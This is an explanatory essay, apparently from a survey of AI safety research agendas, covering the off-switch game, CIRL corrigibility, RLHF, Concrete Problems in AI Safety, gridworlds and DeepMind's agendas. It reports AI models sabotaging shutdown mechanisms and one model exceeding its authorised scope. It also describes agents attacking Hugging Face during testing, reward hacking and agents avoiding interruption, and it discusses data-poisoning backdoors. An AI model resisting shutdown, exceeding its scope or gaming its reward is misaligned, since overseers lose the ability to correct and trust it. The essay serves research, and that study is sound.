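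The game also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information, which the paper acknowledges is an important limitation. Suppose the robot could find out for itself whether the action is worth +10 or −20. It could disable the switch, investigate, and then act only if the action was good. This is worth 8 on average whatever the human's error rate, so it is better than waiting for the human whenever the human can make mistakes. Better sources of information could therefore make a machine more helpful but also harder to stop.

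### When the machine has the wrong model

The robot in these examples is uncertain, but it has considered every possibility that matters and given each a sensible probability. A robot that hasn't done this may misread a correction as a human mistake.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders. Suppose a car assumes that its owner cares only about saving time and money. She orders it to take a slower, more expensive route because the usual road frightens her. The car can't represent any preference that would explain this order, so it infers that she has made a mistake and takes the road she wanted to avoid.

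In their simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the features people cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than one that followed every order. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that followed every order. They therefore recommend erring on the side of including more features.

The paper also proposes a way to check whether a robot's model of human preferences is adequate. One common method of inferring preferences picks the ones that best explain the orders so far. If the model is adequate, a robot using this method should nearly always agree with an order when it is the only one the robot has seen. The robot therefore obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the experiment, and tests how often its model can explain each order considered alone. If the model fails too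 often, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check helped when the model was missing features and did no harm when it wasn't.

Other errors are harder to detect. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), gives an example in which a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus. A machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a bold action worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half. The machine is supposed to learn which kind of person it is dealing with, but in 10% of machines the sign error turns the −50 into +54.

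A faulty machine rates the bold action at either 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever the person wants. If it correctly infers from her orders that she is in the second group, its preference only gets stronger. In five per cent of cases, a faulty machine is paired with a person whom the action harms, for an average loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The most anyone can gain is 2, so people would be better off without the machine. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine also rates the bold action above being off.

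Carey then tries several repairs. If engineers build the machine to obey a shutdown order no matter what it has inferred, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown. She gets 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty machine can avoid the situation in which the switch works, it will. A large reward for shutting down fixes that, but working machines then shut down too. The engineers could try to make the reward exactly equal to what the machine expects from carrying on, but then even a trivial benefit from avoiding the switch, such as reusing its parts, would lead the machine to avoid it.

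Like the braking theorem on ice, the off-switch theorem is still true but doesn't apply here, because its assumption φ is false. φ is the assumption that the machine has the right reward function and initial probabilities. A false assumption is a more serious problem for a shutdown mechanism than for most software, because people need a shutdown mechanism mainly when something else has already gone wrong.

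In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant replies that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, and that Carey's examples didn't lead researchers to abandon the framework. This is a fair defence of the research programme, but it doesn't answer the more specific complaint, because methods differ in how much has to be right before they work, and this one needs a great deal to be right. The same participant concedes that some methods are more fragile than others.

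Carey's own suggestion is more compatible with the framework than his title implies. He wants a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could verify, attached to a machine with no incentive to remove it. He thinks it is feasible to describe such a machine within the same kind of game. Verifying the module is a realistic goal, much like verifying a kernel, but nobody had shown how to guarantee that the machine would have no incentive to remove it when the rest of the machine might contain errors.

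Carey also found a gap in the check that Milli and her co-authors proposed. A machine might be unable to distinguish two actions, such as shutting down and pausing for a moment. Each time the person orders a shutdown, the machine records a pause, so its predictions look perfect. It therefore passes the trial period, and after that it only ever pauses.

MIRI researchers made a related objection, known as "fully updated deference", that a machine has no further reason to defer to people once it has learned everything it can from them. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains this with an AI system that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The system will ask people about the colour because it is uncertain about it, but no protest about the paperclips themselves will change its plan, because it has no uncertainty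 about those.

If the machine had learned people's preferences correctly, its refusal to defer might be harmless, as with the toddler. So this objection, like Carey's, depends on whether the truth was among the possibilities the machine considered at the start. Designers could probably include enough possibilities for a simple household robot, but it is hard to see how they would know whether they had included enough for a machine that acts on the whole of human life.

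### Christiano's proposal

Paul Christiano's FLI project avoided some of these difficulties by giving the machine less to infer. He writes in his summary that keeping a person in charge of every decision is safe, but becomes more limiting and expensive as AI improves. His machine would predict what its operator would have told it to do, which doesn't require a theory of everything the operator values. For instance, a program that pays a company's invoices would only need to predict which ones the manager would approve, and the manager could check a sample.

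Christiano identified two problems. The machine may predict the operator wrongly and do harm, and some decisions are too complex for the operator to judge unaided, so what she would have said may not be a useful guide. Even a machine that predicts her perfectly inherits her mistakes, which is Milli and her co-authors' objection to blind obedience. But its errors would usually be familiar human ones. If the machine correctly predicts that the operator would want it off, it stops without calculating whether she is rational enough to be trusted with the switch.

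Neither approach deals well with people who don't act on their own preferences. Owain Evans's FLI project addressed this problem, using procrastination as one example. Russell's summary warns that a machine should not conclude that people don't mind cancer just because nobody has cured it.

### From "robustness" to "alignment"

In the 2015 text, learning human values was part of making AI robust, and Russell and his co-authors put the word "aligning" in quotation marks. The quotation marks soon disappeared. Fallenstein's abstract for the same grant competition already refers to the "AI alignment problem", and the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) proposes a formal definition of "the value alignment problem". Filan (2021) introduced Hadfield-Menell as a researcher on value alignment when interviewing him for a podcast on AI risk. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*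 notes that recent papers call the CIRL game an "assistance game", because "cooperative" already had another meaning in game theory.

Meanwhile, "robust" took on its narrower meaning, even in Russell's own work. Milli and colleagues, including Russell, call a robot robust if it would act the same way with a wrong estimate of how rational its owner is. This describes how a method behaves under one kind of error, whereas the 2015 sense was much broader.

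This is partly a change of label, since a reader of the 2015 document would recognise the same problem in the 2016 papers. But the new term also separated two groups of researchers. Specialists in altered images could now work on robustness without taking a view on what people want from a machine, and specialists in alignment could assume that the machine's model of the world was correct. The road that frightens the car's owner belongs to both subjects, because the car's model is missing a fact about the world and a fact about her.

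### Preference-trained language models

Human preferences now shape most of the language models that people use, though in a simpler way than the games describe. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano and colleagues, sets out the basic method. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) discusses this method alongside cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and divides it into three repeated steps. The system produces some behaviour, people choose the better of two examples, and a program fits a reward function to their choices. The system then trains on that reward.

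The fitted reward r gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores two points more than B, people should choose it about 88% of the time. The same formula describes the fallible human in the off-switch game, with β equal to 1 and the score difference in place of U. In both cases, the formula accounts only for random slips when the choice is close. But people may also consistently prefer an answer that flatters them, and the program will then learn that flattery is valuable.

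OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), which describes its aim as alignment. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. The lead author was Long Ouyang, whose FLI project had been about programs that do what users mean, and Christiano was a co-author. Two of the 37 grant holders therefore helped develop the most widely used technique for the problem, though they did so at a company and several years later.

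The technique makes models far more helpful, but the reward function is normally a single best estimate. Training therefore doesn't give the model explicit uncertainty about what people want, which is what gives the robot in the off-switch game a calculated reason to defer to them. If such a model accepts shutdown, it does so because training encouraged that behaviour, and no theorem establishes how far the behaviour extends. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), from Palisade Research, reported that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when instructed not to interfere with it.

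Staying within scope is a similar problem for models that carry out long tasks by themselves. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. In terms of the game, a model that exceeds its scope acts at once when it should propose the action and wait.

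The report doesn't establish why this happened. The model may have misunderstood its limits, or training may have rewarded finished tasks so strongly that it discouraged stopping to ask. Clearer instructions might fix the first problem but would do little about the second. Shelving the release was an effective use of human control, and easier than recalling a model that customers already rely on. It protects only the public, though, and a model can already do harm during testing. OpenAI's agents were in a test when they probably attacked Hugging Face in July.

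## Concrete Problems in AI Safety and its 2021 successor

In June 2016, a year after FLI chose its grant winners, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) proposed another way to divide the subject, into five problems for people who train machine-learning models. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, a deep-learning research group at Google, wrote it with John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Paul Christiano of Berkeley.

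In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, Olah (2016) wrote that most earlier discussion of the risks had been "very hypothetical and speculative". The group wanted problems that were ready for experiments.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covers only accidents, meaning cases where a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it does unexpected harm. Amodei and colleagues supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but left it to others. Public debate about accidents had concentrated on superintelligent machines with the wrong goals. Amodei and colleagues thought such extreme cases were unnecessary and could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". FLI had kept the support of sceptics by defining robustness very widely, whereas this paper narrowed the subject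 to failures that a sceptic could reproduce in a laboratory.

### Five ways for a cleaning robot to fail

The five problems come from sorting accidents by where the design process went wrong. The designer may have chosen the wrong objective function, the formula that the system learns to maximise, so that even perfect learning from unlimited data leads to harm. Or the designer may be able to evaluate the right objective, such as by asking a person, but only rarely, so the system extrapolates badly from a few answers. Or the objective may be right, but the system acts on false beliefs because it has too little data, badly chosen data or too simple a model.

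Amodei and colleagues illustrate the problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

| Where the fault lies | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Disable its camera so that it sees no mess |
| Objective too costly to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers |
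| Right objective, harm while learning | Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Right objective, unfamiliar surroundings | Distributional shift | Wash an office pet with soap |

A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the office also has sockets, walls and many other things the robot could damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore consider penalising change in general. If the penalty depends on how much the room differs from its original state, the robot will also resist changes that people make, and might put back every chair they move. A better baseline is the state the room would be in if the robot had done nothing. This is still hard to define, because a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

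*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also considers penalising the robot's empowerment, which is the maximum amount of information that its actions could carry about the future state of the world. But minimising empowerment would clearly not minimise harm. A robot that can only choose whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million homes has one bit of empowerment, while a robot that can make any of 1,024 harmless gestures, and has each one recorded by an observer, has ten bits.

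"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" goes further on reward hacking than the 2015 vacuum cleaner example, in which Russell and colleagues proposed rewarding the robot for a clean floor instead of for cleaning up dirt. The paper's office robot can judge the floor only through its own camera, so it can earn full reward by blocking the camera. Rewarding a clean floor therefore solves the problem only if the robot can't interfere with the measurement.

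In one real case, researchers used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best ones, to look for a circuit that kept time. The search found one that worked as a radio and picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

Amodei and colleagues list ten or so defences against reward hacking and expect none to be complete. For example, a designer could cap the reward, which removes the incentive for wild gambles but not for closing the camera. The designer could also leave a flaw in the system as a trip wire and shut the robot down if it exploits the flaw, but a sufficiently capable robot might recognise the trap and cheat somewhere else.

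For scalable oversight, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes a version of reinforcement learning in which the agent sees its reward on only a small share of its attempts, though the designer still judges it on all of them. The agent has to learn signs of success that are easier to observe, such as a user who looks pleased, and learn when these signs mislead, since the user may look pleased only because the robot has hidden the mess under a rug. As a first experiment, the paper suggests showing the reward in a random 10% of attempts at a simple task, such as balancing a pole, and checking whether the agent learns nearly as well as when it sees every reward. This part draws heavily on one of Christiano's essays and has much in common with his FLI project.

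Safe exploration was probably already the most studied of the five problems. Engineers often handle it by programming in specific precautions, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works if they can list every hazard in advance, which is much harder for a system that runs a power grid. But an agent can often avoid danger with very little knowledge. Amodei and colleagues point out that someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know almost nothing about tigers to see that the book is safer.

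### Distributional shift

Amodei and colleagues use p₀ for the distribution of the training data and p* for the distribution of the data a model receives in use. They assume the developer has plenty of labelled examples from p₀ and few or none from p*. They want the model to perform well on p* often, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or request human help.

The road-sign reader trained on summer photographs fails the second test because it gives no warning in winter. Some of the group had seen the same problem in speech recognition, where systems trained on clean recordings did very badly on noisy ones and were often highly confident in their mistakes.

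"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" first reviews importance weighting, the standard correction that Ziebart's method reverses. It multiplies the weight of each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x). Suppose 10 of the sign reader's 10,000 training photographs show snow, and half the signs have snow on them in winter. Each snowy photograph then gets a weight of 0.5/0.001 = 500. Those ten photographs determine half of the estimated winter accuracy, and a mistake on one of them lowers the estimate by five percentage points. Importance weighting can't correct for snow if no training photographs show it.

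Importance weighting also assumes covariate shift, meaning that the same input still has the same label. Amodei and colleagues object that nobody can test this assumption without labels for the new data. If it is false, the system may fail without anyone noticing.

Other assumptions are easier to test. For example, a developer might assume that each class looks the same as before but has become more or less common. Suppose that 80% of flu patients have a cough, compared with 10% of other patients. If 45% of the patients at a new clinic have a cough, half of all its patients should have flu, because 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%. If 90% have a cough, the assumption must be false, because only 80% would have one even if every patient had flu. The clinic can work this out before it has diagnosed anyone. However, methods of this kind tend to do very badly when their description of each class is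 wrong.

Many of these methods work well only if the true rule is among those the model can represent. Very flexible models reduce this problem but don't remove it. With finite data, even a learner whose options include every computer program can choose only among programs up to a certain length, and the true rule may be longer.

Amodei and colleagues therefore look to econometrics, where researchers had long used *partially specified* models, which make assumptions about only some features of the data. Suppose taxi fares average 2 euros per kilometre at every distance, with random variation around that average. A statistician can estimate the 2 euros from short trips without knowing anything else about the variation, and the estimate also holds for long trips. This works only if the average fare is proportional to distance. If the company gives a discount after 20 kilometres, data from short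 trips won't show it.

Steinhardt and Liang's unsupervised risk estimation belongs to this family because it assumes only that certain errors are independent. It can succeed even when predictions on the new data are poor, as long as it correctly estimates that the error is high.

A more practical approach is to train on several distributions and hope that the model works on a new one. Amodei had found this useful in speech recognition. But developers would still need to test the model on conditions very different from those in training, and the model would have to detect inputs that are too unfamiliar for it to handle.

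A model that detects such an input could respond by referring it to a person, but when the output is complicated it may be unclear what to ask, and in an emergency there may be no time. Amodei and colleagues cite work by Fereshte Khani, Martin Rinard and Liang on finding the uncertain part of a model's answer. *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (Kumar, 2016) lists this work and the paper on risk estimation as results of Liang's FLI grant.

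An agent that can act has more options than a classifier. It can move closer to a speaker it can't hear, practise on accented speech, or try a risky chemical reaction in a controlled setting first. In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described these options as mostly unexplored.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes training a leading speech recogniser on a standard set of recordings and then testing it on noisy and accented speech. The transcriptions may be poor, but the confidence scores should be accurate, so that about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. Anyone with the recordings could run this test to see whether a new method helps.

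### Experiments and guarantees

The speech recogniser experiment shows how far the approach had moved from the priorities document. Russell and colleagues start from the design of an agent and ask what an engineer can prove about it, whereas Amodei and colleagues start from a model that is already trained, or about to be, and ask how to make it fail in a small, repeatable way. They end the discussion of each problem with possible experiments, such as a block-moving task with a new random arrangement of vases each time. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) reported that some of the problems were already going into OpenAI Gym, a collection of practice environments for reinforcement learning.

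*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* praises an "impressive and successful effort" to formally verify an aircraft collision avoidance system, citing work that Platzer co-wrote. But it adds that this research had not dealt much with modern machine learning, "where formal verification is often not feasible". It recommends formally verifying parts of a system, and suggests that engineers might build a small, highly reliable "core" agent to make the rest behave reasonably.

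In terms of φ and ψ, a wrong objective is an error in ψ, and distributional shift usually means that φ is false. The other two problems fit less well. A verified robot can't violate ψ while φ holds, but a robot that is still learning can, since it may need to put the mop in the socket to learn that it shouldn't. "If φ then ψ" also leaves out the difficulty of checking ψ, which matters when an office manager can recognize a well-cleaned room but can't inspect a million of them.

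Experiments made the subject much easier to work on, but their results are weaker than proofs. A robot that avoids the vases in 10,000 random arrangements may still break one in the next, whereas the braking theorem covers every speed and distance that satisfies its assumptions. Amodei and colleagues didn't expect to have guarantees before starting, but they evidently wanted them, since they call for "statistical assurances" about how often systems will fail on new data.

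"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covers security with a single question in a list of related topics: "What can a malicious adversary do to a ML system?" It lists abuse, in which the adversary controls the system and uses it to attack others, as a separate topic. The 2015 definition of security had left out abuse, but "Concrete Problems" only names it.

Dividing the subject by intent is awkward because it can put the same failure in two categories. If snow makes the sign reader misread a stop sign, that is an accident, but if stickers do, it is a security problem, even if the network makes the same mistake for the same reason. Adversarial examples can also arise in the accidents that Amodei and colleagues study. If the reward function is itself a neural network, some inputs may get absurdly high scores, and an agent that maximises reward will look for them as an attacker would, even though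 no hostile person is involved. They suggest training the reward function to resist such inputs.

Control, the question of whether a machine accepts correction, was one of the four headings in 2015 but is not one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper mentions the off switch in a parenthesis under side effects, where it calls shutdown "an interesting problem in its own right" and cites Hadfield-Menell's work.

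"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" comments only briefly on earlier agendas. It credits the priorities document with several other topics "in addition to a (briefer) discussion of AI-related accidents". That is fair as far as length goes, but by the paper's own definition of accidents, much of what Russell and colleagues say about verification, validity and control concerns them. The paper describes MIRI's research as "more philosophical" and says that it had not focused much on modern machine learning. Weld and Etzioni, who had called for safe agents in 1994, wrote mainly about classical planning.

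### The people in both projects

Three of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had taken part in the FLI competition. Amodei had been on the review panel. Christiano held a $50,000 grant, according to *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016). Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, had a grant for a summer school and worked with Liang on the research that Liang's grant supported. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, gave detailed comments on the paper, and the six thank Daniel Dewey, who had co-written the priorities document, for discussions.

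The evidence that the competition produced the paper is weaker than the list of names suggests. The acknowledgements mention FLI money only for Christiano. Half the group worked at Google, and FLI did not fund companies. Open Philanthropy concluded only that its part in the competition may have increased Amodei's engagement with AI safety.

The dates don't settle the matter either. Amodei and colleagues say informal writing by Steinhardt and Christiano in 2015 inspired parts of the paper. Steinhardt's essay on short-term and long-term safety problems is dated 24 June 2015, a week before FLI announced its winners. He was therefore working on these ideas before any grant money arrived, but the essay came five months after the open letter and during a competition he had entered.

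The best evidence of a connection is in the discussion of distributional shift. In his 2015 grant abstract, which Kumar reproduces, Liang proposed models that work across a range of conditions, methods based on moments (averages of the data and of their products), and tests that detect failure in use and trigger a fallback. A year later, Amodei and colleagues covered all of these and, like Liang, used the word "silent" for failures that worried them.

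Even this doesn't show that the grant caused anything. Liang presumably had the ideas before he applied for it, and Steinhardt could have brought them to the paper without the grant. FLI did pay for some of Christiano's time and supported at least two of the studies the paper reviews. Beyond that, the overlap mostly shows how small the field was in 2016, when the same few people judged proposals, won grants and wrote the agendas.

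These connections lasted. Open Philanthropy later recommended $1,111,000 over three years for Steinhardt's students at Berkeley to work on robustness, value learning and other topics. Dewey investigated the grant.

### Robustness as one of four parts

Steinhardt and Schulman returned to the subject in 2021 with Dan Hendrycks of Berkeley and Nicholas Carlini of Google. Their paper, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, revised the 2016 list "with the benefit of five years of hindsight" and divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and *systemic safety*. Systemic safety means using machine learning to reduce dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks and bad decisions by governments.

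Robustness now covers both rare events and adversaries. Even a stop sign can appear in many unusual forms. A driver should ignore one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer, but a self-driving car's training data may include few or no such cases. Hendrycks and colleagues want tests with severe changes of this kind, including some that are hard for people.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" argues, as Gilmer and his colleagues had, that research on adversaries has concentrated too much on tiny pixel changes. It suggests that training a system for the worst an opponent can do may also prepare it for hazards that arise by chance. If so, natural hazards such as snow and attacks such as adversarial stickers might have a common solution, although Amodei and colleagues had put them in separate fields.

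Unsolved Problems in ML Safety, the 2021 successor, also moved part of robustness into monitoring. In Concrete Problems in AI Safety, a robust model had to perform well on new data and detect when it was failing. The 2021 paper puts anomaly detection and accurate confidence scores under monitoring because they help a human operator decide when to override the system. Monitoring also includes the search for backdoors, which an attacker can plant by poisoning the training data. For example, a face recognition system with a backdoor might let in anyone who wears a certain piece of jewellery. The old heading of security is therefore split across three parts: hostile inputs under robustness, backdoors under monitoring and ordinary cyberattacks under systemic safety.

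Hendrycks and colleagues moved reward hacking to alignment and called it "proxy gaming", but they still regard adversarial robustness as part of the solution, for the same reason that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave in 2016.

The 2021 paper keeps little of the 2015 plan to prove properties of an agent module by module. Hendrycks and colleagues write that machine-learning systems "exhibit neither modularity nor encapsulation", so engineers can't easily trace an error to one component. The proofs they ask for are mainly better certificates of adversarial robustness.

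They also pay more attention to the organisations that build the systems. The 2016 rule assigns every accident to a step in technical design. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with real cases to find what such frameworks miss. Hendrycks and colleagues had already blamed two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people within five months, on a company taking shortcuts to keep up with its competitors. An engineer who asked only whether the aircraft's software had the wrong objective or unfamiliar data would miss that cause.

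In a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks explained that the 2021 paper was written for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. Its topics had to make sense to readers who cared only about present systems, much as the 2016 paper's topics did.

The boundary between robustness and alignment is still unclear in places. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as a robustness problem when a digital assistant knows how to pay for a flight with a credit card but books the wrong destination. They call this a "competent error" because the assistant carries out the wrong plan well. One could just as reasonably say that the assistant had the wrong goal, which would make the error an alignment problem.

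## DeepMind's agendas of 2018 and 2025 and the Singapore Consensus

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) had tried to separate robustness from wrong goals with a definition that a computer can check. They built eight small test worlds for reinforcement-learning agents and sorted them into robustness problems and specification problems. The group included Krakovna of FLI and Shane Legg, a DeepMind founder who had been on the organising committee for the Puerto Rico conference. They cite the priorities document as one of four recent attempts to turn worries about advanced AI into technical problems.

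### The boat race and the lava lake

Each world is a grid of at most ten by ten squares, with two scores. The agent sees its *reward* and learns to maximise it. The other score, *performance*, measures what the researchers want, and the agent never sees it. Leike and colleagues call a problem a specification problem if the two scores differ, and a robustness problem if they are identical, because then the agent has the right aim but something else makes it hard to achieve.

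In the boat race, an agent is supposed to sail clockwise round a track. It earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow-marked square in the clockwise direction. But it can also earn 3 points every second move by repeatedly stepping on to an arrow and backing off. Over 100 moves that comes to 150 points, before a fixed penalty of one point per move, which is as much as it would earn by sailing laps. Performance is measured as clockwise motion minus anticlockwise motion, so a boat that goes back and forth has a performance of about zero. The idea comes from the video game CoastRunners, in which an agent exploited a similar flaw.

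In the lava world, reward and performance are the same. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal beyond a lake of lava and loses one point per move. Leike and colleagues train it on one map, then test it on maps where the bridge is one square higher or lower. An agent could pass the test by checking where the lava is before each move, or by learning a route that keeps as far from the lava as possible. They deliberately didn't train it on many different maps, because the test map would then have been another example of a familiar kind.

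They trained two standard deep-learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. Both learned to go back and forth in the boat race. On the new lava maps, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C −78.5. A successful run scores somewhat under 50, and a run spent entirely bumping into a wall scores −100. In some runs the agent did only that, and in others it walked straight at the lava. These averages are probably too high, since the researchers trained each agent 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the results.

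Leike and colleagues suggest that specification problems deserve higher priority, because an agent earns more reward by becoming more robust but has no reason to correct a faulty reward. This argument is only partly convincing, since it applies only to an agent that survives its mistakes and keeps learning from them. An agent that has fallen into the lava can't do either, and the road-sign reader can't learn from its winter mistakes without labels.

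### Specification, robustness and assurance

In 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues on DeepMind's safety team added a third part, assurance, in the post *Building safe artificial intelligence*. The description of *Safe Machine Learning*, a workshop at the leading machine-learning conference ICLR, adopts their division. Specification means defining the system's purpose. Robustness means designing it to withstand perturbations, such as unfamiliar inputs. Assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling what it does, before and during operation.

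Ortega and his co-authors also distinguished three levels of specification, which they nicknamed wishes, blueprint and behaviour. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain them with a robot that moves a mug. The *ideal specification* is what the designer wants, which is for the mug to reach its place in reasonable time with nothing broken. The *design specification* is the formula the designer writes. It might reward the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalise it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. This formula doesn't account for how hard the mug lands, so a robot could follow it perfectly and still chip the mug. The *revealed specification* is the aim that best describes what the robot does.

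The gap between wishes and blueprint can also lead to discrimination. Amazon developed a program to rate job applicants, presumably to find strong candidates. But it trained the program on the résumés of people it had already hired, most of them men, and the program learned to mark down phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Rudner and Toner say it is unclear how much Amazon used the tool. The workshop description lists fairness under specification, whereas the technical headings of 2015 had left it out.

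Later writers disagree about how to define a specification problem. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses "misspecification" for the gap between the ideal and the design, which matches the usage in the gridworlds. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) uses "specification problems" for differences between the intended goal and the resulting behaviour. This second definition is too broad to be much use because it also covers robustness failures, such as an agent walking into lava when its designers didn't intend it to.

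*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* also has a new version of the 2015 vacuum cleaner, which punctures its own bag so that it can keep collecting the same dirt. This is a specification problem. If the cleaner breaks a vase because it has never encountered one and hasn't learned that vases are fragile, the problem is one of robustness. The cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also broke a vase, but there the fault was in the objective. An engineer therefore has to find out why a robot broke a vase before classifying the failure.

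### Translation into the terms of 2015

Much of DeepMind's division translates easily into the language of the priorities document. A wrong requirement ψ is a specification problem, a false environment assumption φ is usually a robustness problem, and assurance takes in control. Applying this to the eight gridworlds gives a rough match:

| Problem | DeepMind's category in 2017 | Closest heading in 2015 |
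|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw in the reward | Specification | Validity (wrong ψ) |
| Harmful side effects | Specification | Validity (wrong ψ) |
| Misbehaving when no supervisor is present | Specification | Validity or control |
| Avoiding interruption | Specification | Control |
| Distribution shift | Robustness | Validity (false φ) |
| Adversaries | Robustness | Security |
| Self-modification | Robustness | Verification |
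| Unsafe exploration while learning | Robustness | Verification, if any |

Verification is the hardest of the 2015 areas to match to one of DeepMind's three parts, because it was a method and the parts are aims that a method might serve. The workshop description puts verification under robustness, which fits a certificate that small pixel changes can't alter a classifier's answer but fits the seL4 kernel less well. A proof that the kernel never mixes up two programs' memory could equally count as assurance, since it gives engineers confidence in the system before they run it.

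The three levels of specification match Boehm's two questions better. His question about building the right system concerns the gap between the ideal and the design, and his question about building the system right concerns the gap between the design and the behaviour. On this reading, verification checks for the second gap, whatever its cause.

Leike and colleagues left formal verification out of their gridworlds because they found it hard to express as a game on a grid. They still considered it a necessary complement to testing, but wrote that verification techniques for deep reinforcement learning did not yet exist.

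A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its reward is always correct. Suppose a robot learns to deliver parcels to reception in offices where reception always has the only red door. In a new office the red door belongs to a broom cupboard, and the robot efficiently delivers the parcels there. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, treats such cases as a gap between design and behaviour, and as one part of the wider robustness problem. In 2015 terms, the assumption φ about the environment is false because the new office differs from the old ones.

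But φ is also false for the lava agent that bumps into a wall, which is a very different failure. The parcel robot is still good at pursuing a goal, so making it more capable would only make it fill the cupboard faster. Neither φ nor ψ describes what a system has learned to aim at, which is what an engineer most needs to know here.

Security, as the 2015 priorities described it, fits only partly into DeepMind's categories of specification, robustness and assurance. DeepMind put hostile inputs under robustness, and in one gridworld an opponent studies the agent's past choices and hides the reward in the box the agent seems least likely to open. The best response is to choose at random, which A2C nearly learned to do. Rainbow relied on the random moves included in its training for exploration, and did badly once these had been almost phased out. This opponent only arranges the environment,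 whereas the 2015 security heading also covered software bugs and intruders. It isn't obvious which of the three categories would cover someone who steals a model by copying it. The workshop description lists privacy under assurance but has no entry for the security of the computers themselves.

Even control doesn't map neatly onto the later agendas. In the off-switch gridworld, one square in a corridor has a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the run. The agent can prevent this by going out of its way to press a button. Pressing it earns more reward, but the researchers want an agent that ignores it. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow was indifferent, as theory predicts for its type of learning, but only after a small code change made it learn from the move it was forced to make instead of the one it had proposed.

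Leike and colleagues classified the off-switch problem as specification, because reward and performance differ, while the workshop description puts it under assurance. Both choices are defensible, since building a switch that works is a matter of assurance, but whether the agent leaves it alone depends on its objective. The 2015 heading of control covered both, which seems more convenient for an engineer who needs to stop the machine.

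### Google DeepMind's approach in 2025

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah and colleagues. The paper sorts risks by the source of the harm into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Suppose an AI assistant deletes a hospital's records. This is misuse if a user told it to in order to cause harm, misalignment if the assistant knew its developers would object, and a mistake if it thought it was deleting duplicates. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, when no single one of them is clearly at fault.

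Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They want developers to prevent misuse by identifying dangerous capabilities early and keeping them from people who would abuse them, through security, restricted access, monitoring and safeguards in the model. They propose two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train an aligned model, with methods such as robust training and amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. The second is to monitor the system and limit its access, so that a misaligned model does less damage.

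Robustness is no longer one of the main parts of DeepMind's 2025 agenda. Robust training is one method of preventing misalignment, and estimating a model's uncertainty is one of several supporting techniques. Wording a request cleverly to get instructions for a weapon counts as misuse. A car misreading a snow-covered sign would presumably count as a mistake, which is outside the paper's main focus. The 2018 agenda had treated both snow and stickers on a sign as perturbations that a robust system should withstand. The 2025 agenda separates such cases by intent, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had done.

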